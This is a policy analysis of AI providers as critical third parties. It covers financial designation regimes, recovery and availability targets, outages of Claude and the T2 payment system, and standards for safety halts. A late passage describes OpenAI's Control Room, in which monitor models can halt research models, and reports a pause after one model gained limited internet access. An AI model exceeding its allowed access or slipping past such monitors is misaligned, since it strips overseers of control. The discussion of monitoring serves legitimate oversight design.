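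Only 24% of surveyed firms reported deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms. A regulator who asks banks to map the clouds and data centres behind their AI will therefore get many blank answers, even if the banks respond honestly.

The 53% figure needs some care because firms judge materiality for themselves, and they rated only about 7% of their systems that highly. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems, so a change at a few large banks can move the averages a lot. The FSB also found that some firms report a bought-in model they have modified as third-party, while others report it as internal. If many choose "internal", the true dependence on outside models is higher than the survey shows.

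### The ECB's paper on shared providers

In November 2026 the European Central Bank published Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, which also covers companies outside finance. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) summarises the paper's main warning, that financial institutions can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. If one bank uses a model to score loan applications and another uses a model from the same provider to detect fraud, a failure at that provider would hit both.

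A bank can also depend on AI through its borrowers. If a borrower has built its business on one provider's model, trouble at the provider may eventually cause the borrower to miss a loan payment. The paper includes a new indicator of how exposed companies are to AI's opportunities and risks, and finds the exposed ones mainly in information technology and finance.

The supporting data measure how widely companies use AI, but not which providers they depend on. In 2025 roughly one in five EU companies used some form of AI, a share about 6.5 percentage points higher than the year before. That figure includes many uses that don't involve foundation models, and it counts a company the same whether it uses AI to write newsletters or to run its warehouse. The paper also warns that its survey results are not directly comparable because they differ in definitions, populations and questions. It calls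 for better data and stronger oversight of critical providers.

The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" amplifies operational risk. This seems right, but the share of banks using AI and the number of providers don't show which banking services would stop in an outage.

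Past outages could help to answer that. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variance of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. Investors apparently relied on ChatGPT enough for its outages to show up in market data. An authority could do the same analysis with call-centre waiting times or hospital discharge records, and find dependence that no organisation had reported. The method only works for activities with hourly records, and it needs enough outages to distinguish a real effect from ordinary variation.

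### The legal tests for designation

A map shows which suppliers matter, but an authority can oversee one directly only if the law allows it. Designation is the formal decision that brings a particular company under oversight, and financial law has three useful versions of it.

In the United States, the council of regulators that designated CLS Bank is the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which acts under Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act. It must first conclude that a utility's failure or disruption could spread serious liquidity or credit problems among financial institutions or markets and so threaten the country's financial stability. It considers the following factors:

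- the total value of the transactions that the utility processes
- its exposure to the firms it deals with
- its links with other utilities
- the effect its failure would have on critical markets, institutions and the wider financial system

The law also lets the council consider anything else it thinks appropriate. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that must include the Treasury secretary, and the company can ask for a hearing first. In 2012 the council designated seven utilities besides CLS Bank, including CME.

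AI providers fall outside Title VIII because it covers only companies that run systems for transferring, clearing or settling financial transactions. Two of its factors would be useless for AI, since an AI provider moves no payments and takes on no trading positions. The other two carry over almost unchanged, because an official can ask how a provider is linked to others and what would happen to its users if it failed without knowing anything about clearing.

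Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) uses four criteria to designate technology suppliers for oversight. The law lists these as the effect that a large failure at the supplier would have on financial services, the importance of the institutions that use it, how far those institutions rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace. Indirect reliance through a subcontractor also counts, so an AI provider behind a bank's software supplier could qualify even if no bank is its customer.

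ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's three financial supervisory authorities made their first list of critical technology suppliers. They collected the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, assessed each supplier with national regulators, and notified those they considered critical. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that a notified supplier has six weeks to object. The law exempts some suppliers, including those that serve only their own corporate group and financial firms that supply technology to other financial firms.

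These registers are the closest thing any regulator has to a dependency map of a whole sector. But they can miss AI models, because a bank can download an open-weight model without signing a contract with its developer. The FSB notes that pre-trained models often involve no formal contractual relationship. An outage at the developer doesn't threaten a bank that has downloaded the model, but many banks could still be relying on the same flawed model without its name appearing in any register.

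The British test is the broadest of the three. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if it thinks a failure in the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are to the financial sector's essential activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* adds that the Treasury generally acts on the regulators' recommendations. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then jointly oversee the supplier, but only for the resilience of its services to the financial sector.

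### Which companies are on the lists

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 suppliers. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, consultancies such as Accenture and Capgemini, telecoms companies such as Orange, and the data-centre companies Equinix and InterXion.

The UK's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026, covering Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). The Treasury expects the total to stay small, though the law sets no limit.

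Neither the EU's November 2025 list nor the nine British designations include a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to foundation models through their clouds, so oversight of the cloud provider may give some protection to a bank that uses a model this way. How much protection depends on whether the regulators count the model among the critical services. A bank that buys the same model directly from the developer gets none, although it depends on the model just as much.

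Overseeing cloud providers also addresses only some of the ways an AI provider can fail. It should reduce outages that begin in the data centre, but the cloud provider usually doesn't decide when a developer retires a model and can't easily tell whether a model's answers have become worse. If the developer runs out of money, there may be nobody to maintain the model, even if the data centre works perfectly.

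In its January 2026 report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to bring the AI and cloud providers that were critical to finance under the regulators' rules for critical third parties. About three-quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI, and the committee thought the authorities' wait-and-see approach exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The rules had been in force for a year but applied to nobody, because the Treasury had not designated any companies. It has since designated the cloud providers.

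The 2026 survey strengthens the committee's case. Over half of the most important AI systems now come from outside suppliers, and most firms rely on assurances that they can't check. Wraight also reports that 40% of respondents now consider critical third-party dependencies a high or severe concern, and 63% expect them to be one within one to three years. The published results don't show which developers' models those systems use. The British test might not justify designating any developer if firms spread their important work over ten and can move it within a day, but waiting is hard to defend if two developers account for most of it. The regulators could find out by asking firms to name the model used in each highly material system, which would take far less work than a full map.

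### Routes that cover the whole economy

A hospital, a water company and a tax office can depend on the same model as a bank. None of them benefits directly from DORA or the British regime, so an official who wants to protect them needs another legal basis.

CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* describes an August 2026 proposal by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to make AI a critical infrastructure sector in the United States, which currently has 16. The sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centres, AI chips and the platforms that deliver models to users. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, argue that AI depends on a handful of foundation models and is built into other critical sectors, so one attack could spread through several of them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security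 Agency (CISA) would be the lead agency, as it already is for eight other sectors.

The definition covers every layer where a shared dependency might go unnoticed, which neither DORA nor the British regime has yet done for AI. But critical infrastructure status mainly gives a sector federal help, including threat intelligence, security tools and assistance with incidents, often free of charge. It doesn't by itself oblige a company to restore service within a set time or to tell customers which data centre it uses. The proposal also concentrates on attacks, although cooling failures and routing errors have caused plenty of disruption too.

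Two former officials who spoke to CyberScoop expect frontier AI companies to come under critical infrastructure protection eventually, but they doubt that a new sector would be simple to run. Matt Hayden, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, predicts a fight over which agency leads, since the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. He recalls that similar efforts for space got stuck on the same problem. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's risk management centre, says the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they work. The ANCHOR-CI programme, which began in July 2026, may offer a quicker way because it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

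The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, mostly applies automatically to medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including cloud services and data centres, instead of relying on case-by-case designation. It requires these companies to plan for business continuity. It has no category for foundation models. A company that sells access to a model through an API arguably provides a cloud service, but the directive isn't clear on this. With automatic coverage, the authority doesn't have to prove that a particular company is critical, but its attention is spread over thousands of companies.

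The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, is closer to the critical third party regime. It would let regulators designate suppliers whose disruption could seriously affect essential services such as energy, water and health. An AI provider could qualify in principle. But each regulator would look at its own sector, so a provider that is moderately important to six sectors might not seem critical to any of them. To identify such a provider, someone would have to combine the regulators' maps of dependence.

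### What "systemic risk" means in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which at first looks like what is missing. In finance, the phrase means the danger that one failure will spread and damage the whole system. The ESRB (2025), the EU body responsible for spotting such dangers, uses it in this sense when discussing AI and financial stability.

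The AI Act uses "systemic risk" for risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities and that could affect the EU market or public health, safety and rights on a large scale. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of business users. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

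None of these duties requires the provider to keep the service running. The incident rules come closest, because a "serious incident" includes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but a three-hour outage is unlikely to meet that definition. The category can also include an extremely capable model with few users, and it may leave out a smaller model that answers half the country's emergency calls. The number of business users is still useful evidence of dependence, and an authority could use it as a first filter when deciding whose customers to map.

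| Route | Who comes under it | Stand-alone AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dodd-Frank Title VIII | Systemically important payment, clearing and settlement systems | Outside the definition |
| DORA | Technology suppliers critical to EU finance | Eligible, but none on the November 2025 list |
| UK critical third party regime | Suppliers whose failure could threaten UK financial stability or confidence | Eligible, but none among the nine designated |
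| US critical infrastructure | Companies in 16 sectors | Would be in the proposed new sector |
| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors | Possibly, as cloud services |
| UK bill, as introduced | Important suppliers to essential services | Eligible in principle |
| EU AI Act | Providers of highly capable or widely used models | Covered, but with no duty to stay in service |

### Does designation protect the market leaders?

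Critics of designation worry that it will entrench the companies it covers. A bank choosing between two models may prefer the one whose provider is under oversight, because that choice is easier to defend to the bank's own supervisor. The largest companies can also afford compliance staff more easily than their challengers. And if investors believe the government would never let a designated company fail, that company can borrow more cheaply than its rivals.

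The British survey partly supports the first of these worries. It found that 81% of firms rely on vendor assurances for systems they don't understand well, which makes an official designation a tempting substitute for their own checks. Some suppliers also seem to see designation as a benefit. When the Treasury designated Form3, a payments technology company much smaller than BlackRock, Form3's chief legal officer welcomed the regime and described how the company runs its service across several clouds.

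However, the burden falls on companies that are already important, and a newcomer is exempt until enough firms depend on it. The designated companies may also have to pay for their own supervision. Fees under DORA are proportional to turnover, and the UK regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). British rules forbid a designated supplier from presenting its status as a regulator's endorsement, and banks remain responsible for checking all their suppliers, including those the Treasury has designated.

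Experience with a different part of Dodd-Frank, which covers large financial companies other than banks, suggests that firms don't always want to be designated. The insurer MetLife sued to escape its designation and won in 2016. The council lifted GE Capital's designation the same year, after the company had sold much of its business. These cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that designation mainly benefits incumbents. They don't prove that OpenAI or Anthropic would resist it, because both companies faced the prospect of stricter capital rules, which AI providers would not.

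Concentration in AI also has causes other than designation. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* reports that the Bank of England's AI Consortium traced it to the "underlying characteristics of AI provision", especially at the model and computing levels. Designation could still add to concentration, and the risk depends on the benefits that come with it. Under Title VIII, a designated utility can get access to accounts and services at the Federal Reserve. The critical infrastructure proposal would give AI companies free government help with security, which a challenger outside the sector's boundaries would not get. The objection that designation adds to concentration is therefore stronger against this proposal than against DORA or the British regime, which offer suppliers very little in return for their duties.

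An official can reduce the risk by designating particular services instead of whole companies, and by removing the designation when users no longer depend on the service. The UK limits its oversight to specific services, and its regulators must periodically review whether each supplier still meets the test for designation. These reviews should be frequent for foundation models, because the leading developer can change several times in a year, as it did in 2024.

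## Set standards for staying in service

Once an authority can oversee an AI provider, it has to decide how reliable the service must be and how quickly it must recover from a failure. Many clearing houses and payment systems might miss the PFMI's two-hour recovery target in a serious disruption, and anyone writing a similar rule for AI can learn from the reasons.

### The two-hour objective

Principle 17 of the PFMI covers operational risk, which includes everything from power cuts to cyberattacks. It has three main requirements for recovery:

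- Critical computer systems should be able to resume within two hours of a disruption. This is their recovery time objective, the longest time a service may take to come back.
- The FMI should be able to complete settlement by the end of the same day, even in extreme circumstances.
- The backup site should have a different risk profile from the main site, so that one flood or power failure doesn't stop both.

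The deadlines exist because banks rely on incoming payments to make their own. A two-hour stoppage usually leaves enough of the day to work through the queue.

CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of PFMI* (2021) examined how 38 infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions had prepared for disruptions. Almost all said their plans met the two-hour objective, but the assessors doubted it and classed the problem as a "serious issue of concern", their most severe kind of finding. A few didn't aim for two hours after a large physical disruption. One admitted that its backup site shared the risks of its main site. A small number had no other way to process urgent transactions if their systems failed, and some of the rest relied entirely on manual, paper-based methods.

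Staffing was a less obvious weakness. Some plans relied on the main site's staff to run the backup as well, either remotely or after travelling there. Some infrastructures had put both sites in the same metropolitan area or within commuting distance of each other. An event that kept staff away from one site could then leave nobody to operate the other, even if its computers still worked.

The assessment surveyed infrastructures that volunteered, and many of its doubts came from vague answers rather than observed failures. The Covid-19 pandemic soon tested the plans for staff absence, and the infrastructures generally kept running with most staff at home. But the pandemic didn't damage data centres, so it didn't test the plans for losing one. The answers were also anonymised, so the assessors couldn't tell national authorities which infrastructures had weak plans. An authority that surveys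 AI providers should keep a record of which provider gave each answer.

### How the euro payment system missed it

On 27 February 2025 a hardware component failed in the systems behind T2 and its sister service T2S, which settles securities trades. According to ESMA's *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), the failure disrupted T2S from 08:07 Frankfurt time and T2 from 10:15.

Reuters (2025) reconstructed what happened next from the ECB's messages and interviews with a dozen people. The central banks' crisis managers first blamed the database that the two systems share. If they had been right, switching to the backup (failover) would have been useless because the backup would have copied the same error. So staff kept the systems offline and searched transactions for the error. They found the faulty hardware only in the afternoon. They started the failover shortly before 16:00, finished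 it at 17:15 and resumed settlement at 18:00.

T2 was therefore out of service for seven and three-quarter hours, almost four times the objective. The failover and restart took about two of those hours. Even if staff had begun them the moment T2 stopped, without taking time to diagnose the fault, they would barely have met the objective. An ECB official told Reuters that the component had several backups, but they didn't take over.

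At 11:30 the central banks opened an emergency channel for critical payments. Banks had to enter each payment by hand, and only a few dozen went through. The systems normally process hundreds of thousands a day. The operators came close to meeting the end-of-day requirement by extending the business day. Clearstream's *T2S* (2025), a notice from a company that settles securities trades, reports that one important cut-off moved from 16:00 to 22:00. Staff then worked into the early morning to clear most of the backlog. More than 15,000 Greeks, mostly elderly and poor, received their welfare payments late, and many people in Austria received their salaries and pensions late. The next day was payday for many public-sector workers, so the same fault a day later could have affected millions of people.

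Backup sites also give little protection against a fault in software that both sites run. The Paypers (2026) reports that one software update caused two short T2 outages, one on 29 June 2026 and another of about 40 minutes on 6 July.

Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution told Reuters that a payment system that never fails may be impossible to build, or may cost more than a few hours of delay would. This is a reasonable objection to ever stricter targets, but a weaker excuse for the 2025 outage, because the Eurosystem had already paid for the backup and did not use it for most of the day.

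### How long an AI service may stop

An AI provider's time limit for restoring service should depend on how long its users have before serious harm begins. There's no particular reason to set it at two hours, because an AI provider has no settlement day. Two hours is far too long for a call centre that uses AI to sort emergency calls, and needlessly strict for an insurer that uses it to write claims letters. A provider could offer several classes of service, perhaps with limits of five minutes, two hours and a day, and the authority could specify the class each use needs.

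Failover should also be easier for AI than for payments. T2's backup must hold exactly the right balance for every bank, or it will create or destroy money. Most requests to a model change no shared record, so a customer's software can resend a failed request to another site. The provider can send 1% of its traffic to the backup and move the rest if the answers look normal, without first diagnosing the fault at the main site. That would avoid a long search for the fault like the one that delayed T2. This approach works less well for saved conversations and for agents, which use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, because the backup needs an up-to-date copy of their work.

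A recovery time objective limits the length of each stoppage but not the number. A service that stops for 100 minutes every week always meets a two-hour objective, yet it is available only 99% of the time. Providers therefore need an availability target too:

availability = 1 − (minutes of downtime ÷ minutes in the period)

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% availability target allows about 43 minutes of downtime. Claude's partial outage of 3 September 2026 lasted about 170 minutes, which gives 99.6% availability for the month if all of it counts as downtime. NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 3, 2026* (2026) puts the end seven minutes later, which still gives 99.6%. The outage would also miss a two-hour objective if the authority counts it as a loss of critical service.

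An availability target can't replace a recovery objective either. T2's target, according to Reuters, is 99.7%, which would allow a service that runs continuously 26 hours of downtime a year. T2 closes at weekends, so its allowance is smaller, but the February 2025 outage would probably still fall within it.

### When is a service down?

On 16 June 2026, about one request in ten failed on several Claude models. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports errors on all Sonnet and Opus models for 37 minutes, then on Opus 4.8 alone for another 80, a total of 117 minutes for customers using Opus 4.8. If every minute with elevated errors counts as downtime, the month's availability is at most 99.73%, which misses a 99.9% target. If only the failed requests count, downtime is roughly 12 minutes (10% of 117) and availability is 99.97%, which easily meets the target.

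Both calculations are defensible. A person who gets an error can usually try again, and if failures are independent, only one request in a hundred will fail twice. But an agent may need 20 successful requests in a row to finish a task. If it doesn't retry, it will succeed only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time.

The table below uses the stricter method, which counts every affected minute as downtime. The August figures come from Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and the 22 September figures come from a later Anthropic notice with the same title. The last row draws on Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026).

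| Date in 2026 | Minutes affected | Month's availability from this incident alone | Over two hours? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 June | 117 | 99.73% | No |
| 24 August | 166 | 99.63% | Yes |
| 3 September | 170 | 99.61% | Yes |
| 22 September | 80 | 99.81% | No |
| 29 September | At least 59 | 99.86% | No |

Each incident alone would break a 99.9% monthly availability target. The three in September lasted at least 309 minutes in total, which puts availability that month at 99.28% at most. Errors rose during these incidents but service did not stop completely, so a method that counted failed requests would show higher availability.

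The incident of 29 September also shows why the authority has to define what counts as recovery. Anthropic had mitigated the first fault by 14:36 UTC, and existing conversations mostly worked again. A second fault then kept many people from signing in or starting new chats, and Anthropic advised those who were signed in not to sign out. Most services had recovered by 14:59, but some messages from that hour may be lost. Measured by whether the model was responding, the service was back after 36 minutes, but a user who had signed out had to wait longer.

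An authority can avoid much of the argument over how to define availability by collecting the share of failed requests for each minute, model and route, including sign-in. The authority and customers can then calculate availability under any definition they like.

### Spare capacity and separate sites

To keep running after losing a site, a provider needs enough chips at its other sites to take over the work. If it has *n* equal sites, it needs 1/(*n* − 1) more capacity than its normal demand, which is 100% extra with two sites and 25% with five. Anthropic's deal for the Memphis sites costs $1.25 billion a month. A provider that spends that much on computing power would pay roughly $310 million a month more for a 25% reserve.

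Chips are also scarce, so money may not be enough to build a reserve. Every idle chip is one that another customer could have used, and if all large providers had to build reserves at once, they would bid against each other and against newcomers for hardware that comes mostly from one company. A cheaper option is to use training chips as the reserve. A provider can interrupt a training run, load the public model onto those chips and resume training later from a saved copy. This delays some research but avoids paying for idle hardware. However, the switch takes time, and some training clusters may be poorly suited to serving customers, so an authority should count these chips toward the reserve only if the provider has shown that the switch works.

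The reserve must also be somewhere the same fault won't affect. For an AI provider, a different risk profile means separate power, cooling and network connections, and preferably a different cloud or data-centre company. Storing another copy of the weights costs little compared with the chips to run them, but each copy is another target for thieves. The law may also prevent a hospital from sending patients' records to a backup site abroad.

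Using separate hardware introduces its own faults. Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms. After Claude's answers got worse in the summer of 2025, engineers outside the company pointed to the difficulty of doing this, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Each platform needs its own software, and the provider has to check that the model behaves the same way on all of them. Using several platforms is probably still worthwhile for the largest providers, but an authority shouldn't require it of a small one.

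Releasing updates to one site at a time is much cheaper because it needs hardly any extra chips. If an update is bad, the other sites keep working. However, improvements and security fixes take longer to reach every site.

### What to do when capacity runs short

Suppose a provider running at full capacity loses 40% of it, and critical users such as hospitals and emergency services make up 5% of demand. If the provider treats everyone equally, 40% of critical users' requests fail. If it serves critical users first, none of their requests fail, and the failure rate for everyone else rises from 40% to about 42%. Giving critical users priority affects other customers very little and needs no extra chips, so it should come before any general requirement for spare capacity.

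The benefit disappears if too many users qualify. If half of all demand were marked critical, ordinary users would get answers to only 20% of their requests. The authority therefore has to keep the list short and tie it to particular uses, so that a hospital's emergency department gets priority but its newsletter doesn't. The provider should also apply priority automatically. T2's emergency channel gave priority to the right payments but could handle only a few dozen, because people had to type them in.

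A provider can also answer more requests with its remaining capacity by using a smaller model. If the smaller model needs a tenth of the computing power per request, the provider in the example can answer every request by moving about 44% of them to it and keeping the rest on the main model. The main drawback is that customers have to test their software with both models. Some customers will prefer no answer to a worse one, particularly where a mistake could injure someone. Each customer should therefore choose in advance whether to accept answers from the smaller model, and the provider should label each answer with the model that produced it.

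A smaller model kept as a fallback may fail along with the larger one if both come from the same provider. *Is Claude down for you?* (McNeal, 2026) lists the seven models affected on 3 September, all from the Mythos, Fable and Opus families. The smaller Sonnet and Haiku models aren't on that list, but they had errors too on 16 June. Switching to a smaller model helps when the provider is short of chips, but not when its sign-in system or request routing fails.

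### Fixed versions and notice before retirement

A provider can spare customers unexpected changes by offering a fixed version, which keeps the same weights and settings under one name, and promising notice before withdrawing it. The notice period should be long enough for the slowest critical users to test a replacement. If a hospital needs six months, 60 days is not enough, even if many programmers could switch in an afternoon.

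Chip scarcity limits this requirement more directly than the others. Every version in service occupies chips that could run a newer model, at every site that offers it, even if hardly anyone uses it. A provider could charge the customers who want a version for longer, or offer it at fewer sites, though it would then need at least two sites with different risks. An authority could also limit the long notice period to versions that critical users have registered. The rule needs an exception for versions that turn out to be unsafe.

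An error in the software that runs a model can change the answers customers receive, even when the model's weights and version name stay the same.

### When the service is up but the answers get worse

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic eventually found three bugs in its infrastructure. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

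One bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more frequent from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September (dates for both bugs quoted in Willison, *Anthropic status*, 2025). In the worst hour, on 31 August, misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests (Briefly, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*). Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company published a technical account and closed the incident on 17 September.

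A measure of availability would have missed all of this because the servers kept responding. A worse answer can also do more harm than no answer. A bank knows to resend a failed payment, but a programmer may unknowingly build on broken code for days.

Small faults are hard to detect even if a standard requires a provider to test its answers continuously. Suppose a provider sends its model 1,000 new test questions every hour and normally gets 90% right. Chance alone will move the score by about one percentage point. If a bug affects 16% of requests and cuts accuracy on those to 60%, the overall score drops by almost five points, which is easy to notice. If the bug affects 1% of requests, the score drops by only 0.3 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The provider would need about 40,000 questions for that drop to be twice the normal variation.

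Scoring each group of servers separately would make faults much easier to detect. If all the bad answers come from one group that handles 1% of traffic, that group's score falls from 90% to 60%, and a hundred questions are enough to detect the drop. The tests need little computing power. A quality standard could require these tests, a public notice when scores fall, and a record of which server group produced each answer. Customers could then find the answers they need to check again.

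### When a provider should stay down

CPMI-IOSCO's *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016) covers the danger of restarting clearing houses and payment systems too soon after a cyberattack. The attacker may still be inside the system, and the operator may not know how much data is corrupt, so a restart could send false payments to hundreds of banks.

The guidance keeps the two-hour objective but separates the ability to resume from the decision to do so. An FMI must design and test its systems so that it can resume safely within two hours. When an attack happens, it should judge whether resuming would increase the danger to itself or others, while bearing in mind that settlement by the end of the day is crucial. It should also plan for missing the objective. Without the requirement to be able to resume within two hours, a poorly prepared operator could claim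 that it was delaying out of caution.

The same distinction works for AI, but switching to a backup site won't fix a dangerous model. After an attack, an FMI can usually try to restore clean software and correct records. If a model has learned to take harmful actions, every copy of its weights has the same flaw, so the provider has to fall back on another model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the detailed arrangements the company has built for stopping its models during research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises the main ones. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. A model must also pass one safety review before employees can use it outside research, and another before public release.

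凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, explains how the halt works. Other models monitor a research model's activity. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay can be up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them at every request.

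Human judgment takes longer. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. This rule requires staff to stop when they're unsure, whereas the PFMI push an operator towards resuming.

Each default suits its setting. A research run has no outside users, so a pause mostly delays OpenAI's own work. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited internet access. If a public model stopped for eleven days with no replacement, it would be available for only about 63% of a 30-day month, and hospitals or call centres might bear most of the harm.

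Control Room also fails closed, so research models stop producing output if it breaks down. An authority should be careful about requiring this for public services. If a control system works 99.9% of the time and shuts everything down whenever it fails, its failures alone use up the entire monthly allowance of 43 minutes. According to the Chinese article, OpenAI's public services have a more centralised design and their own arrangements for taking a model down, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT.

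A provider may also discover a reason to suspend a model only after people have started to rely on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that showed new kinds of failure in limited use inside the company. OpenAI's earlier tests had missed these failures, so it paused access and developed new tests. Only employees were using the model, but a similar discovery after public release would force the provider to choose between cutting off people who depend on the model and keeping it running despite the harm it might cause.

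A rule for public services could make that choice less stark by requiring the provider to keep an older model loaded and ready for critical users. That model would already have passed its safety reviews. The provider could also disable only the dangerous function. A model that misuses its internet access, for example, may still be able to summarise a doctor's notes with that access turned off. Either measure could fail, because the older model may share the flaw and the provider may not know at first which functions are safe.

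If every minute of a safety halt counts against a provider's availability target, its managers have a reason to restart early or never to stop. Not counting halts at all would give them a reason to label an ordinary breakdown as a halt. An authority could exempt halts from the penalties for missing the target, but publish them in the outage record and require the provider to show its evidence for the halt within a few days.

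Before restarting, the provider should explain in writing what went wrong, why it thinks the danger has passed and how it would notice a recurrence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly proposes that, in research, structured safety documentation should be required before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. For a public service, the document should also cover the harm from staying offline.

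## Test providers and enforce the rules

When T2 stopped in February 2025, its operators had a backup and aimed to recover within two hours, but banks still waited for most of the day. An AI provider's recovery plan could fail in the same way, so an authority has to make the provider show that its plans work. The authority also needs some way to act if they don't.

### What financial infrastructures leave out of their tests

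CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of the PFMI* (2022) examined how 37 infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions had prepared for cyberattacks. They volunteered, and in early 2021 they answered a questionnaire about themselves. All of them scanned for known weaknesses and ran penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, at least once a year. The shortcomings were more specific:

- After a significant change to their systems, most did not run a new penetration test, and an even larger majority did not check that their backup data was intact.
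- Some left governance out of their exercises, so they never practised who would take which decision in a crisis.
- Most left their critical suppliers and the infrastructures they were linked to out of tests of their recovery plans. Some also left out their own members.
- A small number had no finished plan for recovering from a cyberattack within two hours, the only finding that the assessors classed as a serious issue of concern. Another small number had a plan but said that an extreme attack would defeat it.

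The infrastructures that admitted they could miss the two-hour recovery target may have been better prepared than some that didn't. Many respondents named no attack that would keep them down for more than two hours, but the assessors suspected that some had imagined milder attacks. If each company writes its own scenario, those that imagine milder attacks will look safer. An authority should write the scenario instead.

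The first shortcoming would probably matter more for AI. A provider may change its models and request-routing software many times a year, and any change can break a fallback that worked last month. The third is just as relevant, because an exercise without the data-centre owner would have missed the cooling failure that stopped trading at CME.

### How clearing houses rehearse a default

Clearing houses have a lot of practice at a different exercise, rehearsing a member's default. The PFMI require them to test their default procedures at least once a year, with their members taking part. In a typical drill, the clearing house pretends that one member has failed and takes a set of positions like that member's. Traders from other members help design trades that would reduce the risk. The clearing house then splits the positions into portfolios and auctions them, and members must price them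 and submit bids before a deadline.

The drill tests whether members can read the files, whether the right people answer the phone and whether the bids arrive on time. It is a much weaker test of the prices, because members risk no money when they bid in a drill. In a real crisis, some members may bid very low or not at all.

Supervisors run stress tests to check whether the money would be enough. The supervisor invents a market shock, such as a collapse in share prices with a jump in interest rates, and chooses which banks fail. Each clearing house applies the shock to its actual positions and calculates its losses after using the failed banks' margin. ESMA, which published its first EU-wide test in 2016, makes the same banks fail at every clearing house at once. A clearing house can't run such a test alone, because it doesn't know what its members owe elsewhere. Three clearing houses may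 each count on the same surviving bank to take over positions, and that bank may have enough capital to help only one of them.

AI customers can make the same mistake with a backup provider. Suppose ten hospitals each account for 4% of provider A's traffic and all plan to move to provider B, whose spare capacity equals 15% of A's traffic. If each hospital tests its switch on a different day, all ten tests succeed. But if A fails, the hospitals send B 40% of A's traffic at once and B can answer only three-eighths of their requests, so someone needs to test all ten switches at the same time.

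Bailey (2026), the head of the FSB, warned about the risks of frontier AI models on 31 August in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, quotes his call for financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Bailey also wants firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", that is, starting with empty machines.

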